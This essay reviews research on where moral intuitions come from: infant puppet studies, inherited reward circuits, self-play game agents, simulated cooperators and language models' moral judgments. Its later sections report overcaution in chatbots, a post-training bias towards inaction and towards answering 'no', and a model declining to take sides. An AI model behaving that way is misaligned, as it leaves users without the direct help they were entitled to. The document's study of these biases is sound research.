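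Railton's account requires a child to care about another person's pain for that person's sake, as well as to model it accurately. He cites studies in which babies of nine or ten months begin to turn their attention from their own upset to another person in distress and show signs of caring. But he says nobody knows the mechanism behind this early emotional interest in what happens to others. He also accepts that every learning system needs something unlearned to start from. If concern for others is part of that starting point, general learning can explain many of people's moral judgments, but a machine with only general learning might predict those judgments without holding them.

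### Babies, puppets and grey balls

Researchers have tried to find the starting point by testing babies, who have had little time to learn. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies of six and ten months a puppet show about a climber with googly eyes who kept failing to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. An experimenter then offered each baby the helper and the hinderer and recorded which one the baby reached for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Babies also tended to prefer the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

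*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so babies may have liked the helper because they enjoyed the bouncing that came with it. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that separated the bouncing from a social cue, the climber's steady gaze towards its goal. She found that babies' preference for the helper depended on the gaze rather than the bouncing.

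Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) tested older babies with animated videos, after detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 reached for the helper. The largest test was *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), part of the ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same experiment. Its 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and could use the data from 567. In the helping condition, 49% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object that showed no sign of having a goal, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

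This is strong evidence that the hill show doesn't produce anything like the preference the original study reported. It is weaker evidence that babies have no such preference at all, because reaching for a puppet is a noisy measure. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene about a ball and measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for. It found that 11-month-olds looked more at helpers, but got mixed results when the same character sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

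Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested five-day-old babies. Each baby watched two silent videos side by side for two periods of up to a minute, and a coder who didn't know which condition the baby was in timed how long the baby looked at each video.

| Experiment | Videos | Average looking time | Babies who looked longer at the first |
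|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One ball approaches another, or avoids it | 44.5 and 25.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| 1, control | The same, but the other ball never moves by itself | 30.6 and 30.8 seconds | 8 of 18 |
| 2 | A ball helps another up a slope, or pushes it down | 45.6 and 30.1 seconds | 14 of 18 |
| 2, control | The same, but the other ball never moves by itself | 31.6 and 37.5 seconds | 6 of 18 |
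| 3 | Helping and hindering again | 45.2 and 28.2 seconds | 14 of 18 |

The controls contained the same upward and downward pushes, so newborns who simply liked upward movement would have preferred it there too. Geraci and colleagues think it very unlikely that newborns could learn the difference between helping and hindering in five days, so they conclude that the ability to tell them apart is partly unlearned.

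The newborn study used small groups. Its preregistered third experiment has no control because the first author moved universities and lost access to newborns. In the second experiment, the difference appeared only in the first viewing. Looking at something also doesn't imply approving of it. The helping ball moves in the direction the other ball was already trying to go, so newborns might just like watching things move in the same direction. According to *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin, who co-led the study, has recently had difficulty replicating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. After what happened to the hill study, it seems wise to wait for other laboratories to repeat this one before relying on it.

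Even a reliable preference for helpers might not be moral. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests that babies who see one character help another may conclude that the helper cares about that particular character, without concluding that the helper is good. A baby who thought this way would have no special reason to reach for the helper, since a stranger who is fond of someone else won't necessarily care about the baby. This might explain some of the failed replications.

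Studies of animals don't show a simple inherited preference either. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* (2025) found no preference among monkeys that watched the hill scene, though it cites earlier work in which chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous human to a selfish one. Geraci and colleagues mention that newly hatched chicks that had never seen another animal seemed to avoid an aggressor more than its victim. If some sensitivity of this kind evolved before humans did, a machine could learn about it from natural history without any records of humans.

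### What genes can specify

Even if newborns inherit a bias towards helpers, that bias is much less specific than an opinion about the dog-sitter, and researchers disagree about whether genes could contain anything that specific.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes mostly can't specify human values directly. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because the nerves from the tongue are in roughly the same place in everyone. But people learn concepts such as "my family" or "a broken promise" during life, and each brain stores them in a different pattern of connections. No gene can contain the instruction "feel bad when the broken-promise neurons fire", because no neurons represent that concept until the person learns it. Turner concluded that human values probably come from learning, guided by fairly simple inherited reward signals triggered by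 things like sweetness, warmth and pain.

Critics replied that long before any animal had complex thoughts, natural selection had built circuits for regulating hunger, finding mates and avoiding injury, which track signals from inside the body. Larger brains evolved around these circuits and stayed connected to them. Genes therefore don't need to locate the concept of food in a learned model of the world, because hunger is already linked to it through the body. Turner thought this sounded right but couldn't see how it made love of family much easier to specify. He added that family love was perhaps not so hard to specify anyway, because a child's family is usually close enough to see, hear and smell.

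Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, also gives learning most of the credit. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he assumes that a brain makes at least two small adjustments a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, in which natural selection makes only one. In most species, everything an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Humans pass on some of what they learn, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

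Pope was arguing about whether AI abilities will suddenly jump, and his figures count adjustments rather than anything moral. Most of a child's billion adjustments probably go into seeing, walking and talking. The larger number also doesn't necessarily matter more. A thermostat setting is a single number, but it controls what the boiler does all winter, and a few inherited rewards could similarly direct a lifetime of learning. The comparison does show that a person's detailed moral knowledge could easily come from learning and culture. That is encouraging for a machine with access to human culture, because the one part in 10,000 that survives in Pope's figures includes everything people have written down.

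Steven Byrnes, who argued that empathy wouldn't last without something to maintain it, suggests what the inherited part might be in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which offers a possible answer to Turner's problem. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that evolution largely specified and that supplies rewards. The small part can respond to crude signs of another person, such as the sound of a voice or the outline of a face, but it can't recognise a friend. Newborns do look longer at faces than at scrambled faces. The large part learns to predict these responses, and eventually the prediction alone sets off the response, for example when someone thinks about a friend in another city.

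In this way, genes could attach a feeling to a learned concept without specifying where the concept is. Byrnes suggests that while this signal is active, the inherited part treats brief echoes of feeling as about the other person, and produces a reward or a penalty depending on whether that person seems to be a friend or an enemy. Someone would then feel bad about a friend's toothache and might feel good about a rival's. This would explain why people feel more for some people than for others, which the story about apes did not.

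The proposal is a sketch, and its circuits are partly guesswork. If something like it is right, the inherited part of morality is small but very important. Describing it might take far less information than describing the moral knowledge it leads to, and engineers could try to build it into an AI.

### Evolved feelings as a definition of human values

Roger Dearnaley thinks evolution can also settle what an AI should try to learn. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that people have as evolutionary adaptations, and the evolved compromises that let them live in groups. Serving human values would then be a scientific problem for an AI instead of a philosophical one. He offers this as an alternative to working out what humanity would want after long reflection, a method whose result nobody can check in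 advance.

On this definition, human values determine the answers to only some questions. Nearly everyone's moral feelings oppose killing all humans and favour fairness, but they leave many other questions open, and different societies can reasonably choose different answers. Dearnaley calls this a partial ordering because it ranks only some pairs of outcomes. The ordering can also include values that depend on circumstances. For example, if people who grow up in danger consistently come to value group loyalty more, that tendency might itself be an adaptation and part of the definition.

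Dearnaley admits that much of current evolutionary psychology is plausible but untested stories, so his proposal identifies a subject for research rather than an answer. He also discusses adaptations that now do harm, such as the love of sugar. Evolutionary theory can explain why people have them but can't determine whether an AI should respect them. He suggests that in cases with serious consequences, the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. This brings back a limited form of the method he wanted to replace.

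One commenter objected that evolved values favour "my tribe", and that concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. Dearnaley reasons that evolved fairness covers all members of the social group, and that in a world of global trade this group includes everyone. But people can trade with foreigners for centuries and still treat them badly, so counting trading partners as group members seems to need a further moral argument. The same commenter pointed out that ambition and the desire to dominate are human values too, and that nobody should want a powerful AI to copy them.

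The research on learning creates another difficulty for Dearnaley's definition. If Nichols is right, people think it worse to push a stranger into a river than to leave him there because adults everywhere scold children mostly for what they do, not for what they fail to do. The judgment would then be nearly universal without being an adaptation, so the definition might exclude it. A definition that covered everything people reliably learn would include it, but an AI would then have to study how people raise their children as well as how their ancestors evolved.

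## What artificial agents develop without human examples

Every child grows up among adults who already have moral opinions, so studying children can't show how much morality someone could develop without that influence. Researchers can, however, train artificial agents without human examples. The best-known method is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. If such agents developed norms that people recognised, this would be a kind of evidence that the ethnographies of 60 human societies can't provide, because the agents don't share human ancestry.

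### Games with a clear winner

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and Japanese chess by playing against itself, without any human games as examples. It played all three at an unprecedented level. DeepMind described a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) thinks the claim that the Go programs learned from a blank slate was overstated. He treats intelligence as the product of experience and of built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing things. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. The Go programs started with the rules and the layout of the board, a method for searching through moves and replies, and network layers that detect a pattern wherever it appears on the board. AlphaGo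 Zero's programmers also used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected. They left this out for chess because they knew, from human knowledge of the game, that it would have done harm.

Marcus is right that the programs started with built-in knowledge, but it didn't include which moves people consider good, and the programs worked that out on their own. For morality, the important built-in part is the scoring rule. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule determines whether the sitter wronged the dog, so agents can't learn morality by self-play until someone decides what counts as winning.

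Success at Go also depends on the players being opponents. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that would earn both players 8 if the human made the best move, but the human does something else and they get 1. An agent that expects the other player to play perfectly, or to play as it does, is not harmed by being wrong in the competitive game but can do very badly in the cooperative one.

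### Colliding in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. Agents trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person playing with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained by self-play, another with a small population of other agents, and the third with a rough model of human play based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

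The third kind scored significantly higher overall. It led in three of the kitchens and roughly tied with the best of the others in two. The result is somewhat fragile because the researchers had excluded games in which people did nothing or just got in the agent's way. When they included those games, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no fixed preference, so they often collided with the agent, which kept pushing until they gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. The gap was smaller with real people than with simulated ones, probably because real people learned to work around the agent.

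These agents had reached an arrangement that worked but happened to differ from the human one. But Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most such failures occur because people lead the agents into situations they never met in training, where the agents don't know what to do. Gessler and colleagues therefore consider the original game a poor test of coordination, and designed new kitchens where even experience of every situation isn't enough to coordinate well.

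Later agents have done much better with people, without training on human games. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this with a generator that can produce more than 10¹⁷ kitchens, and its self-play agent cooperated better with people than agents trained with a variety of partners. In one kitchen in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people scored higher with an agent trained on several conventions than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25.

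In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in varied kitchens with varied partners. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner. In two kitchens, 73 people played with agents trained by six methods. They scored highest with this agent and rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

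Zhang and colleagues' agent practised with partners that had all trained by self-play across many kitchens but still had different habits. When a cook stood below a pot, holding an onion and facing left, some partners tended to move left and others to turn to the pot. So varied experience didn't lead them all to one way of working. The agent succeeded because it had met many habits and could adjust to a new one, though it had to watch a new partner at work to find out what that partner's habits were.

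Some human preferences also have nothing to do with the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although it takes many extra moves. Agents trained only to score well all make onion soup, so an agent that then trains with them never encounters a partner who makes tomato soup, and it disrupts the player's plan. An agent could learn to allow for such preferences in general, but it couldn't derive this player's dislike of onions from the rules of the game.

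### Two strangers at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In the version without talking, players choose their orders at the same time and often need help from someone they can't consult. One player's support for another's attack has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs allies, it averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the full game, they placed one agent among six copies of another, so the single agent would score one-seventh, or 14.3%, if the two were equally good. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-start" agent was trained much like DORA but started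 from networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA wasn't simply a weak player. SearchBot did terribly among DORAs, and DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on human games. It had apparently learned a way of playing that worked well among its own kind and less well elsewhere. (No people took part in the seven-player tests, so the evidence about human play comes from agents that learned from it.)

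The second training run used the same rules and method with different random numbers, yet the two DORAs fitted in badly with each other. This is a small counterpart to Yudkowsky's claim that rerunning the Earth wouldn't necessarily produce anything like humans. Game theorists had already shown that repeated games have many equilibria, and the two learners seem to have settled in different ones. The human-start agent seems to have settled in a third, where it could beat SearchBot easily. But it also kept choosing among moves that the human-trained network suggested, so its starting point may not fully explain the difference.

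DORA learned something closer to a rule about which side of the road to drive on than to a rule about betrayal. Agents that trained together could coordinate their attacks, but the scores don't show whether they treated anyone fairly. Conventions can still be unfair, like the custom that gave blues a larger share than greens.

Later Diplomacy research used human data again. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes agents that look for strong moves but are penalized for straying too far from what a model imitating human players would do. These agents can predict human moves at least as well as a model that only imitates humans, and they play much better.

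### How the Bayesian Reciprocator decides whom to help

The agents in the kitchen shared a reward, so they had no temptation to cheat. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied agents that do. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values other players' gains only as far as it believes that they decide in the same way:

value of an action = own payoff + (belief that the other is a Reciprocator) × (other's payoff)

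Suppose Bob is a Reciprocator and can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is also a Reciprocator, 0.25 that she is selfish, and 0.25 that she is an altruist who helps everyone. Giving is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to him and keeping is worth 0, so he gives.

Then it is Alice's turn, and she keeps. If players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, a Reciprocator or an altruist would have kept only by accident, while a selfish player would have kept 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls to

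(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

Giving is now worth −1 + 0.09 × 3 = −0.73, so he stops.

Suppose instead that Bob kept first, by accident, and Alice then kept as well. A Reciprocator would also have kept, because she would have thought Bob was selfish. Bob works this out, and his belief that Alice is a Reciprocator rises to about 0.66, so he gives next time. Her belief about him, which had dropped to 0.09, returns to 0.5, and she gives again. Each of them has kept only once. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns would go on copying the refusal until another accident ended it.

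Bob can do this only by considering what Alice believes about him, which could lead to the same kind of regress as Critch's two civilisations simulating each other. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by having each player keep track of what both of them have seen and of what anyone would conclude from it.

The types then competed. A program generated a new game for every meeting, with different costs, benefits and options, and players occasionally copied another player's type, usually a successful one. Selfish players won when pairs met only once or twice, but Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings, Reciprocators stayed ahead as long as fewer than about 30% of actions went wrong. They also did well when no pair met twice, provided enough people could watch. But they failed in that setting once observers misperceived about 7.5%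 of actions, because each observer assumed that everyone had seen the same thing.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against players that always defect, players that always cooperate, tit-for-tat, two more forgiving strategies, one that changes its move only after a bad result, and one designed for extortion. The Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of actions went wrong, but the Reciprocator still won at two or three times that error rate.

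Reciprocators behave much like humans in some ways, refusing to help those who have cheated others and rewarding players who also refuse. But the researchers supplied the reciprocity. They wrote the rule for valuing others, provided the list of types, and set the opening belief at 0.5 to encourage early cooperation (other values gave similar results). Selection then favoured what they had written. This is good evidence that reciprocity can survive competition, but weak evidence that agents would discover it unaided.

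The Reciprocator stops helping people once it is confident that they are altruists. If Bob becomes 90% sure that Alice is an altruist, he can be at most 10% sure that she is a Reciprocator, so giving to her is worth −0.7 or less. He will accept her help and give nothing back, which most people would call exploitation. Her kindness to selfish players shows that she is an altruist, so the more generous she is, the sooner he stops caring about her. He would treat the dog no better, since it will never be a Reciprocator. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator".

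### Crossing the desert to help

Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test for artificial agents. An agent that helps for moral reasons should keep helping even as it has to give up more to do so, but in nonmoral matters its choices should still depend on how much it has to give up.

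In one simulated orchard, a tall agent can pick and eat any fruit but can't tell red from yellow. A short agent can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees. The short agent shows which fruit it wants by trying to grasp it, and the tall agent can help by picking that fruit and dropping it. In some versions, a desert separates the yellow fruit from the red. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent gives up by helping.

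The short agent can do nothing in return, which makes it a little like the dog. The tall agent has a reason to help only because the researchers changed its reward:

reward = fruit eaten − β × (how far it is ahead of the short agent)

The second term, based on recent rewards, is zero when the tall agent isn't ahead. Three tall agents were trained, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and tested on deserts up to a third wider than any in training. As the desert grew, the agent with β at 0.75 kept helping more than the one at 0.5. The agent at 0.25 stopped as soon as helping required any sacrifice.

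Mao and colleagues say that nobody can yet conclude anything about these agents' morality, because their study didn't test a morally neutral behaviour. The agents might just be inflexible, and the researchers doubted that a tall agent would act differently if the short one disappeared. The reward is also an odd way to represent concern for others. It penalises an agent for being better off than its companion, so the agent could in principle avoid the penalty by eating less, and it has no reason to help a hungry companion when both are equally hungry. The agents learned how to help and how far to go, but only after the researchers had decided that the short agent mattered and how much.

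### Hunter-gatherers who have read everything

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a richer simulation, in which language models play hunter-gatherers who collect plants, hunt together, talk, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. Prompts assign the types, and children inherit them. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps.

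| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs and universal agents in 12. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them and might well attack. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, and that universal kindness does best when it is hard to judge others, because nobody can misread it. The hidden-types result fits this conclusion, but when agents had less time to talk, reciprocal agents survived in one more run than universal ones. With only four runs per setting, a difference of one run is weak evidence for or against the conclusion.

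The definition of selfishness also affects the result. Selfish agents have children but don't look after them, and newborns are so weak that they usually need food from a parent. A selfish family line therefore starts with a serious handicap, regardless of how other agents judge it.

The larger problem is that the agents had already learned human morality from text. A model told to be selfish was trained on many stories about selfish people, including how others find them out and how they turn on one another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts drive individual behaviour, and claim only that nobody prescribed which type would win. But the winner depends on how the agents treat each other, and they may be acting out what human writers expect. The researchers repeated the first setting with two other language models, and kin-focused agents did best again. The result is therefore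 not a quirk of one model, but all three models were trained on human writing.

The other agents described here avoid this problem because they learned nothing from human writing. But their worlds are much simpler, and programmers chose what they would value. A better test would combine the two approaches by putting agents with no knowledge of human writing in a world with food, children and danger, and letting selection change what they find rewarding, including whether another agent's hunger bothers them.

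The Reciprocator's success suggests that many populations in such a test would come to return favours and shun cheats if they met often enough or could watch each other. Their conventions would probably differ from one run to the next, as DORA's seem to have. It is much harder to predict whether any of them would endure serious hardship to help a companion who could never repay them, because in the experiments so far a programmer has always decided this in advance.

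## What language models learn from human writing

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of text by people who got their moral intuitions in the usual ways. The models have neither relived evolution nor worked out morality from first principles. The 2008 exchange hardly covered learning from text, although Yudkowsky did mention people's words as one place where an AI could find human morality.

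In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word the author used more probable. Suppose a story reads, "When she heard that he had gone on holiday and left her dog alone, she was". A model that gives "furious" a higher probability than "delighted" will do better than one that does the reverse. Nobody has to label the sentence as moral. Over trillions of words, the procedure strengthens anything in the model that helps predict what people praise, resent and forgive.

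The second stage, post-training, turns the model into a chatbot. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer.

### Verdicts and scenes

Much simpler methods can also recover moral attitudes from text. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) traced attitudes to slavery and democracy over centuries by tracking which words appeared near those terms. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, estimated how morally charged more than 20,000 words were in each decade since the 1850s. Researchers can measure this today by asking people what comes to mind when they hear a word such as "smoking" and counting the moral words in their answers. For earlier decades, Ramezani and colleagues trained a network to estimate what people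 would have answered from 400 million words of old and recent American text.

For 937 words, the estimates correlated at 0.67 with people's answers from between 2011 and 2018, so they account for about 45% of the variation in those answers. There are no such answers from earlier decades, so the researchers could check only that the estimates changed as history would suggest, for example that countries and alliances became more morally charged when they went to war.

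Language models learn more about morality from some kinds of writing than from others. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), researchers further trained two small models on passages about animals. Passages that took a position, using moral vocabulary, explicit evaluations or emotion words, moved the models towards concern for animal welfare. Hedged writing and concrete descriptions of how an animal looked or sounded moved them slightly the other way. On average, the models did not infer a moral conclusion when a description left it unstated.

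These models had one billion and seven billion parameters, far fewer than the best current ones, and the effects were weaker in the larger model. If the pattern holds more widely, the machine in the sealed room would learn a lot about injury from field notes on apes but would not learn to judge it right or wrong, because the notes describe many injuries and almost never call them wrong.

### What a correlation of 0.95 means

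*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early measurement. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated 464 scenarios that people had already rated in published studies. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, where 1 would be perfect.

That is impressive, but it is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose half the scenarios in a test are terrible and half are fine. The average human ratings cluster around −3 for the terrible ones and +3 for the fine ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A crude machine gives every terrible scenario −3 and every fine one +3. Its correlation with people is

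3/√(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95

This machine can distinguish murder from helping a neighbour, but it can't predict which of two terrible acts people would consider worse. GPT-3.5 may have done much better than that, but the correlation alone doesn't show that it did.

An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts on 1,618 real dilemmas with the full distribution of human verdicts on each. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but less well as disagreement increased. They also drew on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their verdicts.

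Researchers have no single accepted measure of moral competence in language models. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence* reviews tests built from moral questionnaires, a measure of moral development stages and 1,367 invented scenarios, and finds that they lead to different conclusions about how capable the models are.

### New cases, new wording and other countries

GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of the 464 scenarios and their results, because they came from published work. A better test uses material that the model can't have seen. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained. Most of these experiments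 were about political and social attitudes rather than right and wrong, but the results make it hard to believe that models only repeat memorised answers.

Models have more trouble when a small change in wording changes the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a word or two so that the meaning changed a lot. In one scenario, somebody cuts off a village elder's beard to shame him, and they changed "shame" to "shave". People's ratings changed a good deal, while the models' ratings stayed much closer to the ones they had given the originals. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices by people in psychology experiments. The models seem to have relied partly on what a scenario resembled.

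Irrelevant detail can have a similar effect. Six leading models generally did better than non-experts at identifying and weighing the moral features of standard short scenarios. When researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the important facts among unimportant ones, several of the models did worse than the non-experts. Real life is more like the second test, because the important facts usually come mixed with irrelevant ones.

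Most of the text that models learn from also comes from a fairly small part of humanity. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared GPT's answers to an international values survey with those of people in 65 countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models dilemmas about whom a car should spare, in more than 100 languages. The models' agreement with human preferences varied considerably by language.

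Some of this gap may come from how researchers phrase their questions. A model that answers like an American by default might do better if asked how a Jordanian farmer would answer. But instructions can't supply information that was missing from the model's training text. If no book, court record or website describes a village's opinions about cousin marriage, a model can only guess them from what has been written about other villages.

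### A lean towards doing nothing

Language models also differ from people in their moral judgments in ways that a shortage of training text doesn't explain. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the chatbots were more altruistic than people. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do more good overall, the chatbots were more reluctant to act than people.

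In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while the people did not. For example, if a nurse asked such a model whether to report a colleague, it might answer "no", and it might also answer "no" if she asked whether to stay silent.

Researchers can separate a model's bias towards inaction from its bias towards answering "no" by asking each question both ways. For example, suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to "Should I act?" and 60% of the time to "Should I refrain from acting?" It chooses inaction 80% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second, an average of 60%. It answers "no" 70% of the time on average. Compared with an even split, it leans towards inaction by 10 points and towards "no" by 20.

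A third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from that training. This makes sense, because a company has more to fear from a chatbot that recommends a harmful act than from one that recommends doing nothing. Because this training can exaggerate a distinction that people already draw, a chatbot's verdict about the stranger in the river is poor evidence of what it learned from human writing.

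The chatbots in that study date from 2024, but post-training still affects which opinions models express. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete sentences such as one about whether a married woman should take a paid job. In 94 of 300 attempts, the model commented on the question instead of taking a side, so they had to restrict its answers to positive and negative ones.

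*Token and Taboo* raises the concern that training a chatbot to be harmless by current standards might make it worse at working out truths that are taboo today. In America in 1850, it was taboo to say that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships. A chatbot trained to be harmless by the standards of that time would have avoided saying so, and might have been worse at working out that it was true.

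### Morality as a separate subject

In *Morality first?*, the philosopher Sharadin (2024) objects to teaching an AI common-sense morality before it has learned about other kinds of value, such as humour, good manners, self-interest and truth. He thinks this approach makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which he doubts: that morality matters most, that the same methods will later work for the other values, and that values interact mainly by outweighing one another.

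His most interesting argument is about the third. A joke can be funnier because its target is a terrible person, or less funny because everybody loves the target. The moral facts change how funny the joke is, which may in turn affect whether telling it is acceptable. If values often work like this, a system that learns moral verdicts in isolation from other values will get even those verdicts wrong. A test of isolated moral verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem, because it leaves out the same things as the training.

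Sharadin claims only that many philosophers think values work like this and that developers shouldn't assume they're wrong. The objection applies more to post-training than to pretraining. Pretraining doesn't put morality first, since novels and quarrels mix it with jokes, manners and ambition. In post-training, raters usually score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and hardly ever for being funny.

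He also objects that a system trained on human ratings can learn whatever its teachers want it to think. He compares it to a device that reports whatever weights people tell it to, when they wanted one that could weigh things. The comparison will persuade rationalists more than others, since it assumes that there are moral facts to measure. Even a system that represented every value correctly would have to decide what to do when a joke is both funny and cruel. Sharadin thinks developers must either make such choices openly or leave them to users.

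### Knowing the rule and killing the animal

Accurately predicting moral intuitions doesn't show that a model holds them, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting text by people with opposing moral views. A model that could continue an abolitionist's letters but not a slave owner's would score worse than one that could continue both. Which of these people a chatbot resembles when it acts depends on its later training and its instructions.

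Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Developers could use its answers to guide other systems, so part of the problem looked easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part was making it care. His side of the 2008 exchange mostly supports this account. Barnett still has a point, because developers benefit from having a usable model of human judgment before anyone builds a dangerously powerful AI.

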